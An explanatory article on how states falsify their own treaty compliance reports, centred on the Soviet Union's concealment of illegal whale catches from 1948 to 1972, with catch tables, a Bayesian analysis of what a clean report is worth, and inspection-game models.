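# Deliberate falsification by states of their own treaty compliance reports

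## How states report on their own compliance, and how a report can mislead

Many treaties depend on each member state to report on its own conduct. A government counts its missiles, whale catch or carbon dioxide emissions and sends the figures to a treaty body or the other parties in a declaration, or self-report. It falsifies the declaration if it knowingly gives untrue data or omits required data. Two of the largest known cases are Soviet. Whaling fleets hid illegal catches from 1948, and the biological weapons programme continued after the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban. Rival states that agreed to declare their AI chips, data centres and training runs would likewise have to decide how far to believe each other's declarations.

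### Why treaties rely on self-reports

Koremenos and Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, examined a random sample of 235 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection. Of these, 134 set up some system for monitoring compliance, and 76 state explicitly that someone will collect compliance data. In 53 of those 76, the member states collect the data themselves. The texts of more than half of those 53 don't name anyone to check what the states submit.

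| Subject of treaty | Members supply the data themselves | No checker named for self-reports | On-site inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 91% | 75% | 0% |
| Environment | 76% | 46% | 41% |
| Human rights | 42% | 75% | 16% |
| Security | 67% | 33% | 83% |

The groups are small (the middle figure for human rights is based on eight treaties), and the count covers only what negotiators wrote down, so it misses checks that developed later in practice. Still, negotiators more often write inspections into security treaties, where a lie could lead to war.

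Most other treaties do not use outside monitors to check states' reports, and the usual explanation is sovereignty. GAO's *Literature on the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (1999), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that scholars cited sovereignty more than any other reason. Some governments see outside monitors as a foreign police force, and self-reporting avoids that objection. Treaty bodies also have little money and few staff. In 1990, the secretariats of eight major environmental agreements had between 4 and 20 staff each and budgets of at most $3 million. Only one of the eight agreements, the convention on trade in endangered species, gave its secretariat specific authority to assess compliance.

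Even a well-funded inspectorate has to ration its visits. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention usually make regular visits no more than three times in ten years. Inspections are expensive partly because treaties, for fairness, generally apply the same checks to every party, including the many that nobody suspects.

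Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that any inspection good enough to show that a state is not arming may also show an enemy where and how to attack it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that broad arms limits would have needed because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. A self-report avoids this danger by letting the government choose what to reveal, but that also lets the government lie.

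### What happens to a report after filing

States send their declarations to different recipients depending on the treaty. Parties to the landmine ban send theirs to the UN Secretary-General. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention send theirs to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has its own inspectors. The United States and Russia exchanged missile data directly, through centres they had set up for the purpose.

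If the treaty body has staff, they then compile the figures and compare them with earlier ones. Other parties may ask for clarification, preferably in private. The Soviet-American missile treaties had standing commissions to handle such questions. Mayhew and colleagues blame the collapse of one of those treaties in 2019 partly on the two sides' failure to make full use of its commission.

If a state's answers are unsatisfactory, some treaties allow a challenge inspection, in which inspectors investigate what is in effect one party's accusation against another. UNIDIR and VERTIC's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute and a London verification centre, explains the voting rules. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless the treaty body votes to stop it. Under a "green light" rule, it needs a vote in favour, which makes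 it easier for the suspect's friends to block. By 2003, states had seldom asked for such inspections.

All this assumes that somebody suspects a violation. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, asks who can notice one. An exporter who runs into an illegal trade barrier notices at once, knows which country is responsible and complains to its own government. Nobody feels the effect of a hidden weapons stockpile, so inspectors and intelligence services have to detect violations of arms treaties. Victims of human rights violations notice them, but the offender is their own government, and most human rights treaty bodies do little more than collect governments' reports.

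The better-equipped bodies carry out "verification", a term whose meaning varies. UNIDIR and VERTIC define it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply, and they count a state's own declarations as a "passive" form of it. That definition is too broad where the concern is lying, so here verification means checking a declaration against evidence that the declaring state does not control, such as an inspector's count, a satellite image or another country's trade records. A second form from the same ministry would not qualify. For greenhouse gases, the guidelines of the UN's climate science panel, which the GHG Institute quotes in its training material, suggest comparing a national inventory with measurements of the gases in the atmosphere.

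### Confidential, unverified and false

A report is confidential if few people may read it, unverified if nobody has tested it against independent evidence, and false if it does not match the facts. These are separate properties, but people easily assume that a report nobody outside has seen has not been checked, and that an unchecked report is probably untrue.

An organisation can check on a state without publishing what it finds. In the International Monetary Fund's older practice, as Dai describes it, staff visited a member's capital, studied the country's economic position and reported to the executive directors, and the Fund usually kept the information from the public. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, argue that secrecy can even help to expose violations. Governments often withhold evidence against one another for fear of revealing an intelligence source or a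 commercial secret, and they are more likely to share it with an organisation that can keep it confidential.

Publishing a state's report does not guarantee that it is accurate. GAO's 1999 review repeats a scholarly judgement that compliance with whaling quotas was "nearly perfect" from 1946 until the early 1960s. That can be true only of the catches that governments reported, because Soviet fleets had been hiding illegal catches since 1948.

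A false report can also pass an inspection. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that, in rare cases, a violator may welcome inspectors so that it can claim a "clean bill of health" afterwards.

### The kinds of false report

A government that wants to mislead has several ways to do it:

- Invented figures: Soviet whaling officials sent in catch numbers that they knew to be untrue.
- Omitted sites: Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, discovered in 1991, while inspectors concentrated on the material and facilities that it had declared.
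- Relabelled activities: the Soviet Union placed much of its biological weapons work in a nominally civilian organisation.
- Partial admission: a government owns up to a small programme that it has already closed, and so draws attention away from a larger one that is still running.

Each of these calls for a different check. Mayhew and colleagues distinguish the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. An inspector can test correctness by going to a declared base and counting. Completeness means that no base is missing from the list, which visits to the listed bases cannot establish. With relabelling, the building is where the government said it was, and the inspector has to judge what people do inside. A partial admission affects the report's readers more than the inspector's method, because it looks candid and the other parties may stop asking questions.

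Many bad reports involve no lie. By February 1996, only 29 of the 36 states that GAO reviewed under the UN climate convention had supplied any data on their 1990 emissions. GAO attributed the gaps largely to vague reporting rules, which the parties had worked out only after some governments had submitted their reports. Some developing countries lacked the officials and the baseline data to report under the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, and reporting improved once a fund paid for both. A report is falsified only if the government knows it is wrong, which is hard to establish from outside, though the direction of the errors gives a clue. Honest mistakes should sometimes make a state look worse than it is, so suspicion is reasonable if every mistake makes the government look better and money and training do not fix the problem. This pattern is not proof, because a neglected office that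 misses things will also undercount.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that 20% of the parties to a treaty are violating it. Every honest state files a clean report, and so do 95% of the violators. (The figures are for illustration; how often states really lie is a separate question.) Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a state with a clean report is a violator:

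$$P(\text{violator} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.95}{0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80 \times 1} = \frac{0.19}{0.99} \approx 19\%$$

The report lowers the estimated chance that the state is cheating only from 20% to 19%, because violators and honest states submit nearly the same report. If half of violators confessed, a clean report would lower the estimate to 11%, but a state that violates the treaty has a strong reason to falsify its report too. If the estimate started at 50%, a clean report would lower it only to about 49%.

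The example can be extended with an inspection that catches 60% of violators and never accuses an honest state. Out of 1,000 states, 990 file clean reports, and 190 of those are violators. Inspectors catch 114 of these violators and miss 76. That leaves 876 states with both a clean report and a clean inspection, and 76 of them, or about 9%, are violators. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the inspection rather than the report.

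The 60% detection rate must apply to all violators, wherever they hide the evidence. If inspectors visit only declared sites, and only a third of violators break the rules there, the true detection rate is 20% and the final figure is about 16%.

The assumption of no false alarms matters less for a clean result than for a bad one. Coe and Vaynman make this assumption in their model, where monitoring can miss secret arming but never reports arming that didn't happen. If inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of honest states, the figure for a clean result stays at about 9%, but only about three in four accusations are correct, so a guilty government can plausibly claim that it was wrongly accused.

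A declaration is still useful even when nobody believes it, because it commits the government to a list. Once a state has declared all its missile bases, a missile anywhere else is a violation, and inspectors do not have to argue about its purpose.

### When cheating pays

A government that weighs the matter coldly will cheat if

$$G > p \times C$$

where $G$ is the gain from the violation, $p$ the probability of exposure and $C$ the cost of exposure. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out a simple version as a game between a lawbreaker and an inspector. The lawbreaker keeps a profit if he escapes and pays a fine if he does not. Because capture costs him the profit as well as the fine, $C$ is the sum of the two. If every suspect faces an inspection that works 60% of the time, cheating pays only when the profit is more than one and a half times the fine. If the inspector turns up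 half as often, it pays as soon as the profit exceeds about 43% of the fine.

A state's gain from a false report depends on the advantage the violation brings and on what all other states have given up, so the temptation to cheat grows as disarmament succeeds. Mayhew and colleagues point out that hiding 10% of 4,000 warheads matters much less than hiding 10% of 100, and that one or two hidden warheads could be decisive in a world that had abolished the rest.

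The probability of exposure depends on how large and visible the activity is, how many insiders know of it, how many independent sources the other parties have, and how inspectors schedule a limited number of visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) derives the best schedule against a violator who can count the visits. If the inspector has one visit for two periods, the violator plans one violation, and the penalty equals the reward, the inspector should visit in the first period with a probability of only one third, because an early visit leaves the second period unguarded. An inspector who can commit to such a random schedule in advance does better, because the other side then complies for as long as any visits remain.

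The cost of exposure is whatever the other parties are willing to impose, such as sanctions, an arms race or war. In the model of Coe and Vaynman the main penalty is the end of the deal itself. A state stays honest if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W - V)$$

The right side is the temptation to arm secretly. It equals the chance $\lambda$ that a round of secret arming succeeds, times the advantage $W - V$ of being armed over being caught and punished, minus the cost $k$ of the effort. On the left, $S$ is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, and $\delta$ discounts the future. The violator loses $S$ if the arming succeeds and the weapon becomes obvious, or if the effort fails and monitors detect it, which they do with probability $\tau$. If a deal is worth little to a state, the others therefore have little to threaten it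 with, however good their monitors are.

If nobody checks the reports, filing a false one adds almost nothing to $p$, so any real risk of exposure has to come from outside the reporting system, such as from spies, defectors, satellites or stray trade records.

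## Soviet whaling from 1948 to 1972: how illegal catches were reported as legal

Fifteen governments, including the Soviet Union's, signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) in Washington. The convention created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which sets catch limits, seasons and the list of protected species, but relied on each government to report its own catches. From 1948, Soviet fleets killed almost any whale they found, and Soviet officials altered the records to make the catch look legal. The large-scale fraud lasted until 1972, when foreign observers came aboard.

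The first Soviet factory ship in the Antarctic, the Slava, began work in the 1946–47 season. A factory ship processes whales at sea, and smaller boats called catchers do the hunting. Norwegians sailed on the Slava for its first two seasons, and *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) says this is why the illegal catches began only in the third.

### What whalers had to report, and to whom

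Governments sent their data to the International Bureau for Whaling Statistics in Sandefjord, Norway. For every factory ship and land station, they had to report the number of whales of each species caught, lost and processed, and the quantities of oil, meal and other products. For each whale processed, they also had to report the date, approximate latitude and longitude, species, sex and length, which crews measured on deck with a steel tape.

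The IWC limited the Antarctic fleets' total catch of baleen whales, which filter their food and have no teeth, and counted it in blue whale units (BWU). One unit stood for one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, because each of these was assumed to yield about the same amount of oil. Governments also had to report the units taken within two days of the end of each week, and the running total determined when the season closed for all fleets. Regardless of the total catch, commercial whalers could not take right whales, gray whales, calves or mothers with calves, and the main commercial species had minimum lengths.

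The convention required at least two inspectors on each factory ship, but the ship's own government appointed and paid them. It also required governments to report the violations their inspectors found, and it banned bonuses to catcher crews for forbidden whales. These rules did not provide verification, because the Soviet government controlled all the evidence.

### How officials edited the catch

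Ivashchenko and colleagues reconstructed the procedure from interviews with former whalers and biologists and from fleet reports that the state had kept secret. Crews first recorded each whale accurately on a card called a "whale passport". The catcher's crew entered the species, time and position of the kill on the front, and on the factory ship's deck a scientist usually filled in the back with the sex, length, blubber thickness and stomach contents. A seaman also entered the main details in a register. Nobody had much reason to falsify these records, since the state classified them all.

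The falsification started during the voyage. Every day or every week, the ship's inspector and an officer called the Engineer of Whaling, who normally plotted the catcher boats' positions, "cleaned" the records. They deleted protected species or replaced them with fin, sei or minke whales, which the fleet could usually take legally. They also deleted calves, nursing females and undersized animals.

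If a whale was slightly under the minimum length, the record-keepers sometimes added half a metre or a metre to its recorded length. The fleets calculated their output from a table that converted length into weight, so these additions overstated the tonnage, and crews sometimes compensated by recording a large whale as shorter than it was. The resulting data had an unusual distribution of lengths, with no undersized whales, many just above the legal minimum, and then a dip.

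Soviet whalers also had to hide where and when they caught whales. In November 1966 the Sovetskaya Ukraina fleet killed 238 humpbacks in ten days off Oman, Pakistan and north-western India, where the convention barred factory ships from taking baleen whales. Clapham and Ivashchenko's *A Whale of a Deception* describes a two-week sweep of these waters in which almost every catch was illegal. The official record omitted such catches.

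At the end of the season the inspector and the engineer went through everything again, sometimes with the fleet's scientists. They left in a few violations to make the record look realistic. The file then went to the Ministry of Fisheries in Moscow. One former inspector remembered fleets sending false data straight to the Bureau in Norway, but others insisted everything passed through the ministry. Ivashchenko and colleagues find the second version more likely, because somebody had to keep the fleets' combined totals within the quota. If they are right, the state itself falsified the reports, and this was not just a case of crews deceiving their own government.

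Soviet institutes and ships' officers kept the true catch figures secret. Research institutes usually burned the passports after a few months. On the way home, officers told the crew what to answer if asked how many whales they had caught. Berzin, a whale biologist who condemned the illegal hunting in secret reports, admits in his memoir *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* (2008) that he served as the whaling expert for a regional censorship office, where he did his best to prevent leaks.

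Inspectors of the Dalniy Vostok, a North Pacific fleet, listed some common substitutions in 1967: an undersized fin whale was reported as a legal sei whale, a blue whale as a fin whale, and a right whale as two humpbacks. The last substitution would not have made the catch look legal, because the IWC had protected North Pacific humpbacks the year before. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell compared the fleet's internal documents for that season in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (2013). The scientists and inspectors recorded 36 humpbacks and 132 right whales, while the fleet's production report listed 267 humpbacks and no right whales. The Soviet Union reported no North Pacific humpbacks to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics in Norway.

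There were therefore three accounts of the same season, two of them false. It is unclear why anyone would falsify a production report that was itself secret. The falsification also raises the question of whether the "true" figures are reliable, since they come from the same archives. Former participants told the researchers that the scientists' and inspectors' reports were the accurate ones, and the researchers used those wherever they could.

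### Reported and actual catches

Soviet biologists and foreign colleagues have been correcting the catch record since 1993, and their totals differ slightly from paper to paper. The figures below all come from one table in Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014). The table includes some catches made after 1972.

| Ocean and species | Reported | Killed | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
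| Antarctic, 1946–86: all species | 185,768 | 338,336 | +152,568 |
| Antarctic: humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | +46,011 |
| Antarctic: southern right | 4 | 3,368 | +3,364 |
| Antarctic: blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | +9,384 |
| Antarctic: sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | +41,313 |
| Antarctic: fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | −7,971 |
| North Pacific, 1948–79: all species | 169,615 | 194,177 | +24,562 |
| North Pacific: sperm | 132,505 | 157,680 | +25,175 |
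| North Pacific: right | 11 | 681 | +670 |
| North Pacific: bowhead | 0 | 145 | +145 |
| North Pacific: sei | 11,363 | 7,698 | −3,665 |
| Both oceans: all species | 355,383 | 532,513 | +177,130 |

The abstract of the same article gives a slightly higher total of 534,119 whales killed, of which 178,726 were unreported. Almost all of the difference comes from sperm whales killed in a few North Pacific seasons whose true records are missing. The table adds 4,000 whales for those seasons, while the abstract's total is consistent with adding 5,600, the estimate in the North Pacific paper.

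According to the table, the Soviet Union left a third of the whales it killed out of its reports. Across the species it under-reported, it omitted about 190,000 whales. It also reported about 13,000 whales, mostly fin and sei, that it had not killed. These invented catches offset some of the omissions in the total, so the one-third figure understates the falsification.

The Soviet Union left out the largest share of its catch where the rules were strictest. It reported one in 18 of the humpbacks it killed in the Antarctic and roughly one in 840 of the southern right whales it killed. Even small catches could do great damage. Soviet whalers killed 681 right whales in the North Pacific, 529 of them on the eastern side, where a later estimate put the surviving population at about 30.

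The Soviet Union reported 87% of its North Pacific catch, a much higher share than in the Antarctic, partly because intensive whaling in the North Pacific was shorter and involved fewer fleets. But Ivashchenko and colleagues warn against assuming that these reports were accurate, since many entries gave a false species, sex or length.

### One fleet's season in blue whale units

For three seasons, from 1959–60 to 1961–62, the Soviet Union agreed to keep its Antarctic catch to 3,000 BWU, or 20% of the total limit. By the last of those seasons it had four fleets there. One of them belonged to the new Sovetskaya Rossiya, the largest whaling factory ship ever built. According to its secret report, this fleet took 131 blue, 796 fin, 2,176 humpback and 646 sei whales in 1961–62. In BWU that is

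$$131 + \frac{796}{2} + \frac{2176}{2.5} + \frac{646}{6} \approx 131 + 398 + 870 + 108 = 1507$$

One fleet had therefore used half of the allowance for all four, when an equal share would have been 750 BWU. The fleet also killed 1,274 sperm whales and 23 right whales. Neither is counted here because sperm whales had no value in BWU and hunting right whales was banned.

The humpback figure is uncertain. *Catches of Humpback Whales, Megaptera novaeangliae, by the Soviet Union* (Clapham, Mikhalev and colleagues, 2009) lists 1,688 humpbacks for this fleet and season. That would lower the result only slightly, to about 1,312 BWU, or 44% of the allowance.

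The Soviet fleets exceeded their quota in other seasons too. In 1962–63 they took about 4,350 blue whale units (BWU), almost 34% of the whole Antarctic catch, under an agreement that gave them 20%. In 1966–67 the Soviet quota was 1,067 BWU for three fleets, and the Sovetskaya Rossiya fleet alone took 1,018. Between 1968 and 1972, as the quota fell below 1,000 BWU, the three fleets took 2,134 to 2,674 BWU every season.

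### Why report whales that nobody had killed?

Reporting fin or sei whales that were never caught seems harder to explain than omitting real catches, because every fin or sei whale reported used up some of the Soviet quota.

Reported catches of some species exceed the real ones, most likely because the fleets had to account for the products of whales they had caught illegally. The convention required figures for oil and meal as well as for animals. A right whale yields a great deal of oil, so if the fleets left one out of their reports, they had to attribute its oil to legal catches. Ivashchenko and colleagues give this explanation, and the substitutions that the Dalniy Vostok's inspectors listed fit it well. After 1972, whalers on the Sovetskaya Ukraina called such invented catches "air whales" and also used them to meet catch targets for particular areas.

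Ivashchenko and Clapham are more cautious. They consider the reasons "not entirely clear" and point out two possible mismatches to hide. A fleet might need its catch figures to match its production targets at home, or the country might need them to match the products it sold abroad, and each would require different false figures.

The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey has suggested that Soviet ships may have exaggerated their catch during the season so that the running total would reach the limit early. The Bureau would then order everyone to stop, and the Soviet fleets could carry on without competitors or witnesses. Nobody has tested this properly against the catch data. Ivashchenko and Clapham checked only briefly and did not find enough over-reporting to shorten a season.

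The overall totals also count against Dorsey's idea. The Soviet Union reported killing blue, fin, humpback and sei whales in the Antarctic equivalent to about 36,700 blue whale units, but it actually killed about 64,900 units. Reports that low would tend to keep a season open. A fleet could still have inflated its weekly notices in a particular year and corrected them later, so the totals don't rule the idea out, but supporting it would require week-by-week evidence.

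Some of the under-reporting is puzzling. In 1964 Soviet fleets killed 1,409 humpbacks in the North Pacific but reported 242, even though the IWC did not protect the species there until 1966. Ivashchenko and colleagues guess that officials feared criticism from other IWC members if the reported catch rose too sharply.

### The plan

Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* calls the Soviet slaughter perplexing because it lacked the usual motive for poaching, which is money. The state owned the whaling fleets and did not require them to make a profit. Some secret reports do mention profit, and the big new fleets seem to have earned one until the end of the 1960s, but it is hard to say what profit meant in an economy where the state set the prices.

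The fleets had to meet monthly, annual and five-year targets set by the State Planning Committee. Workers received a bonus of 25% of their salary for meeting a target and 60% for exceeding it by 20%. Captains who fell short risked demotion, and workers with poor ratings were not rehired, which mattered because whaling was among the best-paid jobs in the country.

Planners often raised a fleet's target after it exceeded the last one. In 1961–62 the Sovetskaya Rossiya had a target of 128,500 tonnes and produced 141,939. Planners set the next season's target at 138,150 tonnes, which added more than two thirds of the surplus to the old target. The fleet exceeded that too, producing 153,985 tonnes. In some years the new target had no obvious connection with the last result, but a crew that wanted its bonus generally had to kill more whales each year, from shrinking populations.

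The targets also rewarded killing more than processing. The ministry measured gross output by the weight of the whole animal, as it did for fish, so a whale that arrived rotten counted in full even if the crew threw it straight back into the sea. When workers had more whales than they could handle, they often stripped the blubber and discarded the rest.

Crews earned bonuses on total output, much of which came from forbidden animals, so the Soviet Union was breaking the convention's rule on bonuses as well as its rules on whales. Inspectors received bonuses too. An inspector who stopped an illegal hunt would have cut his own pay and that of everyone else on the ship, and he would still have had months to spend with them.

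### What the inspectors wrote

The inspectors' secret reports are the best evidence that the plan drove the illegal catch, because the inspectors were responsible for enforcing the rules and explained at the time why they had not.

In 1966 the inspectors of the Dalniy Vostok recorded that 4,391 of the 6,006 whales the fleet caught, or 73%, were taken in violation of the regulations. The fleet still missed its target. The inspectors explained that "all departures from the rules of whaling were allowed" because the fleet could not have met the plan with legal catches alone.

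The following year's report opens with the inspectors' main task, which was to help fulfil the plan and also to reduce violations. The fleet had missed its target for August. In September a scout ship found right whales off Sakhalin, and the catchers killed the whole group within a week. The fleet took 126 right whales there and beat its monthly output target by 69%. Over the full season it reached 121% of its annual target. Ivashchenko and colleagues found no other case of a fleet passing the threshold for the 60% bonus, although they had few Antarctic reports to examine. Illegal whales made up 68% of the catch by number.

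The report for 1968 shows that officials in Moscow had conflicting aims. The inspectors had forbidden the fleet to hunt undersized sperm whales, but it could find few others. After repeated requests from the ship, Sergey Studenetskiy, a vice-minister of fisheries, sent a coded telegram suggesting that the inspectors and captains work together to ensure the "unconditional fulfillment of the plan target". By 23 May the fleet had reached a new area and begun what the inspectors called the "large-scale extermination of undersized whales".

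Later, two more telegrams arrived at the same time. In one, the first vice-minister, Vladimir Kamentsev, called the illegal whaling unacceptable. In the other, two officials proposed adding 12,000 tonnes to the fleet's plan. The inspectors obeyed Kamentsev and gave the captains the strictest warnings. The captains then tried to avoid nursing females, and for three days they caught nothing. The killing resumed because the fleet could not meet its target without it.

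Some officials occasionally objected, but production took priority each time. Ivashchenko and Clapham do not know why they objected. The officials may have cared about the rules, or they may have wanted a letter on file in case of trouble.

Fines for illegal catches were small compared with pay and bonuses. In 1968, inspectors on the Vladivostok fleet listed 869 illegal whales. The ministry imposed 91 fines on 21 people, for a total of 1,540 roubles, or about 73 roubles per person. Average basic pay on one whaling fleet was about 3,600 roubles a year in 1964, so the season's fines cost the average offender about a week's wages. A worker on that pay would have earned a bonus of 900 roubles if the fleet met every target.

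Soviet whaling complicates the simple model in which a government weighs the gain from cheating against the damage from exposure. The people who gained were crews, captains and officials with targets to meet, while exposure would have embarrassed the country as a whole. People on the whaling ships could take part just to earn their bonuses, whether or not they thought the deception served the national interest, and the ministry handled the false reports.

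### How false data changed the size limit for sperm whales

The IWC used the Soviet reports to decide what whalers could kill, and in one case the false data led it to make the rules worse.

Female sperm whales are much smaller than males, so the IWC believed that its minimum length of 11.6 metres (38 feet) would indirectly protect most females. Soviet fleets ignored the limit. In the North Pacific in 1967, undersized whales made up 72% of the Dalniy Vostok's catch and 86% of the Vladivostok's. The fleets' scientists wrote that some groups of sperm whales in the hunting areas were up to 95% female.

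To hide this, officials changed the sex of the whales on paper. The figures for 1970 and 1971 together, from the North Pacific paper, are these:

| Sperm whales, 1970–71 | Killed | Reported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Females | 9,011 | 1,789 |
| Males | 5,725 | 12,290 |
| Total | 14,736 | 14,079 |

The reported total was only 4% below the real catch, so someone who compared the number of carcasses with the number declared would have found little wrong. But females made up 61% of the real catch and 13% of the reported one.

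Other IWC members concluded that whalers were taking too many males. In 1972 the IWC lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards the smaller females. Soviet whalers had already severely depleted the females, and the new limit made more of them legal to hunt.

The sources disagree on the length limit that applied before the 1972 change. Ivashchenko and Clapham put it at 11.6 metres, but the list of regulations in the North Pacific paper gives it as 35 feet (10.7 metres), which had been the limit for land stations. Both agree on the lower limit that replaced it. Japanese whalers also falsified the sex and length of sperm whales, though on a smaller scale than the Soviet Union.

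### The collapse of the humpbacks

In the Southern Hemisphere, the main damage came from catches that other countries did not know about. Humpbacks feed in the Antarctic in the southern summer and then migrate north past Australia and New Zealand, where land stations hunted them under annual quotas. The Soviet fleets killed 25,474 humpbacks in two seasons. Clapham and colleagues suggest that the fleets concentrated on humpbacks because the species was probably the most abundant in the area and so the quickest way to meet the plan.

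The table lists each season's Soviet catch next to the catches by land stations later the same year. Tangalooma was the larger of two stations in eastern Australia, and Norfolk Island lies between Australia and New Zealand.

| Antarctic season | Soviet humpback catch | Following year on the coast | Tangalooma: catch / quota | Norfolk Island: catch / quota | New Zealand: catch |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
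| 1957–58 | 2,235 | 1958 | 600 / 600 | 120 / 120 | 183 |
| 1958–59 | 4,039 | 1959 | 660 / 660 | 150 / 150 | 318 |
| 1959–60 | 12,945 | 1960 | 660 / 660 | 170 / 170 | 361 |
| 1960–61 | 12,529 | 1961 | 591 / 660 | 170 / 170 | 80 |
| 1961–62 | 5,507 | 1962 | 68 / 600 | 4 / 170 | 32 |

The whaling stations at Tangalooma and on Norfolk Island filled their quotas in 1960, after the first of the two huge Soviet catches. Within two years they could find almost no whales, though their quotas had barely changed. The stations in eastern Australia and New Zealand closed as a result.

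In 1962 the Soviet scientists on the Sovetskaya Rossiya, led by Berzin, wrote in a report that the three humpback stocks off Australia and New Zealand were "almost completely wiped out". In January alone the fleet had killed 373 humpbacks, 42 of them no more than eight metres long, and almost all the whales of about that size were calves. The scientists did not blame the whalers, who they thought had no other way to fulfil the plan. Other countries never saw the report, although some had begun to suspect that something was wrong.

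The Soviet Union shares responsibility with other whaling nations. Among the humpbacks that fed south of western Australia, other nations killed about 18,200 between 1949 and 1962, roughly twice the known Soviet catch there. In the feeding area of the humpbacks that migrated to eastern Australia and New Zealand, Soviet fleets killed about 22,600 and other nations about 15,600. Legal hunting alone would have put pressure on these whales, but those who set the quotas could not allow for catches they did not know about.

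The IWC gave all southern humpbacks complete protection in 1963. Soviet fleets killed almost 5,000 more over the following ten years. In a population model from 2008, the humpbacks of eastern Australia were at 27–31% of their original number, and those of the Pacific islands farther east were at 20–25%.

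## Suspicion at the whaling commission and the delay of outside observers, 1954 to 1979

Other whaling countries suspected the Soviet Union of cheating from the early 1950s, but no government formally accused it at the IWC. In 1954 Norway proposed putting foreign observers on factory ships. The Soviet Union, often with help from Japan, delayed the proposal until 1972. Even then, the observers missed or ignored some illegal catches.

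### The warning signs

The earliest complaints were about the dates of the hunt. Rival crews saw Soviet ships killing whales before the Antarctic season opened and after it closed, and also in temperate waters where they should not have been whaling. Soviet officials answered that the fleets arrived early and left late because they stopped in the tropics to train harpooners. The British whaler H. K. Salvesen tried and failed to organise a boycott of the IWC's meeting in Moscow. Ivashchenko and Clapham warn against giving these early critics too much credit, because Soviet under-reporting was still fairly small and the critics may simply have distrusted the Soviet Union.

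The Soviet delegation's votes also attracted attention. In the 1950s it supported lower catch limits and opposed opening an Antarctic sanctuary to whalers. When seven governments objected to a limit of 14,500 BWU, the Soviet delegates said they were surprised. At meetings of Norwegian whaling companies and officials in 1960, some participants concluded that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limits and supported them only to restrict its competitors. They were right about the cheating, but the votes were weak evidence of it, since a country that wanted to conserve whales would have voted the same way.

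In 1958 the Soviet Union announced a large expansion of its Antarctic whaling. It went from two fleets to four, but its quota stayed at 20% of the total catch. Ivashchenko and Clapham think two fleets could easily have taken that quota, and they find it curious that nobody raised the matter officially. The extra fleets were a less clear sign of false reporting at the time, because other countries also had too many ships. Under the shares agreed in 1962, each Soviet fleet had 5% of the total catch, while Japan and Norway had seven fleets each and slightly less than 5% per fleet. The Soviet Union stood out only by the 1964–65 season, when each Japanese or Norwegian fleet had at least 7% of the total and each Soviet fleet still had 5%.

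There was also an innocent explanation, that the Soviet state did not mind losing money. The whaling historians Tønnessen and Johnsen calculated in 1982 that in the early 1960s the Soviet fleets spent 2.4 times as much producing whale oil as it would have cost to buy. The historians had unknowingly used the false catch figures, which omitted whales and so made the fleets look as wasteful as many foreigners expected Soviet industry to be.

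The collapse of the humpbacks off Australia and New Zealand was harder to dismiss. At its 1963 meeting the IWC "took note" of a very sharp rise in deaths among the two groups that fed south of those countries. The whales were disappearing much faster than the declared catches could explain, and Ivashchenko and Clapham consider large illegal catches the only plausible explanation. This evidence did not require anyone to have seen a Soviet ship break the rules, but it also did not show who was responsible.

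Two metal tags pointed more directly to the Soviet fleets. Biologists fired such tags into living whales, and whalers who later found one in a carcass were supposed to return it with details of the catch. *A review of Southern Hemisphere humpback whaling by period and catch location*, by Seyboth, Paarman and colleagues, lists returned tags among the main sources of knowledge about whale migrations. Probably through an oversight, Soviet fleets returned two tags to the IWC that biologists had fired into humpbacks, and reported them as found in a sperm whale and a fin whale. The biologist R. G. Chittleborough published the discrepancy in 1965 without naming the country.

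The tags were independent data, because the biologists had recorded the species before any Soviet official handled the whale. An inspector could list a humpback as a fin whale in the ship's records but could not change the tagging record. Still, nobody investigated further, and two tags could show only two false entries, which a defender of the Soviet Union could have called clerical errors.

### How the Committee of Three treated the Soviet data

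The IWC's scientists had a more systematic reason for doubt. *Some developments in Antarctic whaling, 1962–64* (1964) reports that in 1960 the IWC set up a committee of three experts in population dynamics to investigate the Antarctic stocks. Sidney Holt, Douglas Chapman and Kay Radway Allen, known as the Committee of Three, produced the IWC's first formal assessments of whale stocks.

One of their main measures was catch per unit of effort, such as the number of whales a catcher boat takes in a day's work. When whales become scarce, crews have to search longer for each one, so a falling figure suggests that the stock is shrinking. The average length of the whales usually falls too, because fewer survive to full size. Both figures declined steadily in the data from every other country, but the Soviet figures were "all over the place", as Holt later put it.

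Data from other countries also contained inconsistencies, but the committee could explain those. It left out most of the Soviet catch and effort data and analysed the rest. At an IWC meeting in the early 1960s, the Soviet fleet commander Alexei Solyanik privately advised Holt that the committee "should not waste too much time" trying to make sense of the Soviet figures.

Leaving out the Soviet data was a sensible way to detect the decline in whales, since scientists could see it in the other fleets' catch rates. After the committee's work, the IWC reduced the Antarctic limit to 9,000 BWU for 1963–64 and 4,500 for 1965–66. But to work out how many more whales a stock could lose, scientists needed the full number killed, and the missing catches were still unknown. Excluding the data also spared the Soviet government from having to explain its figures.

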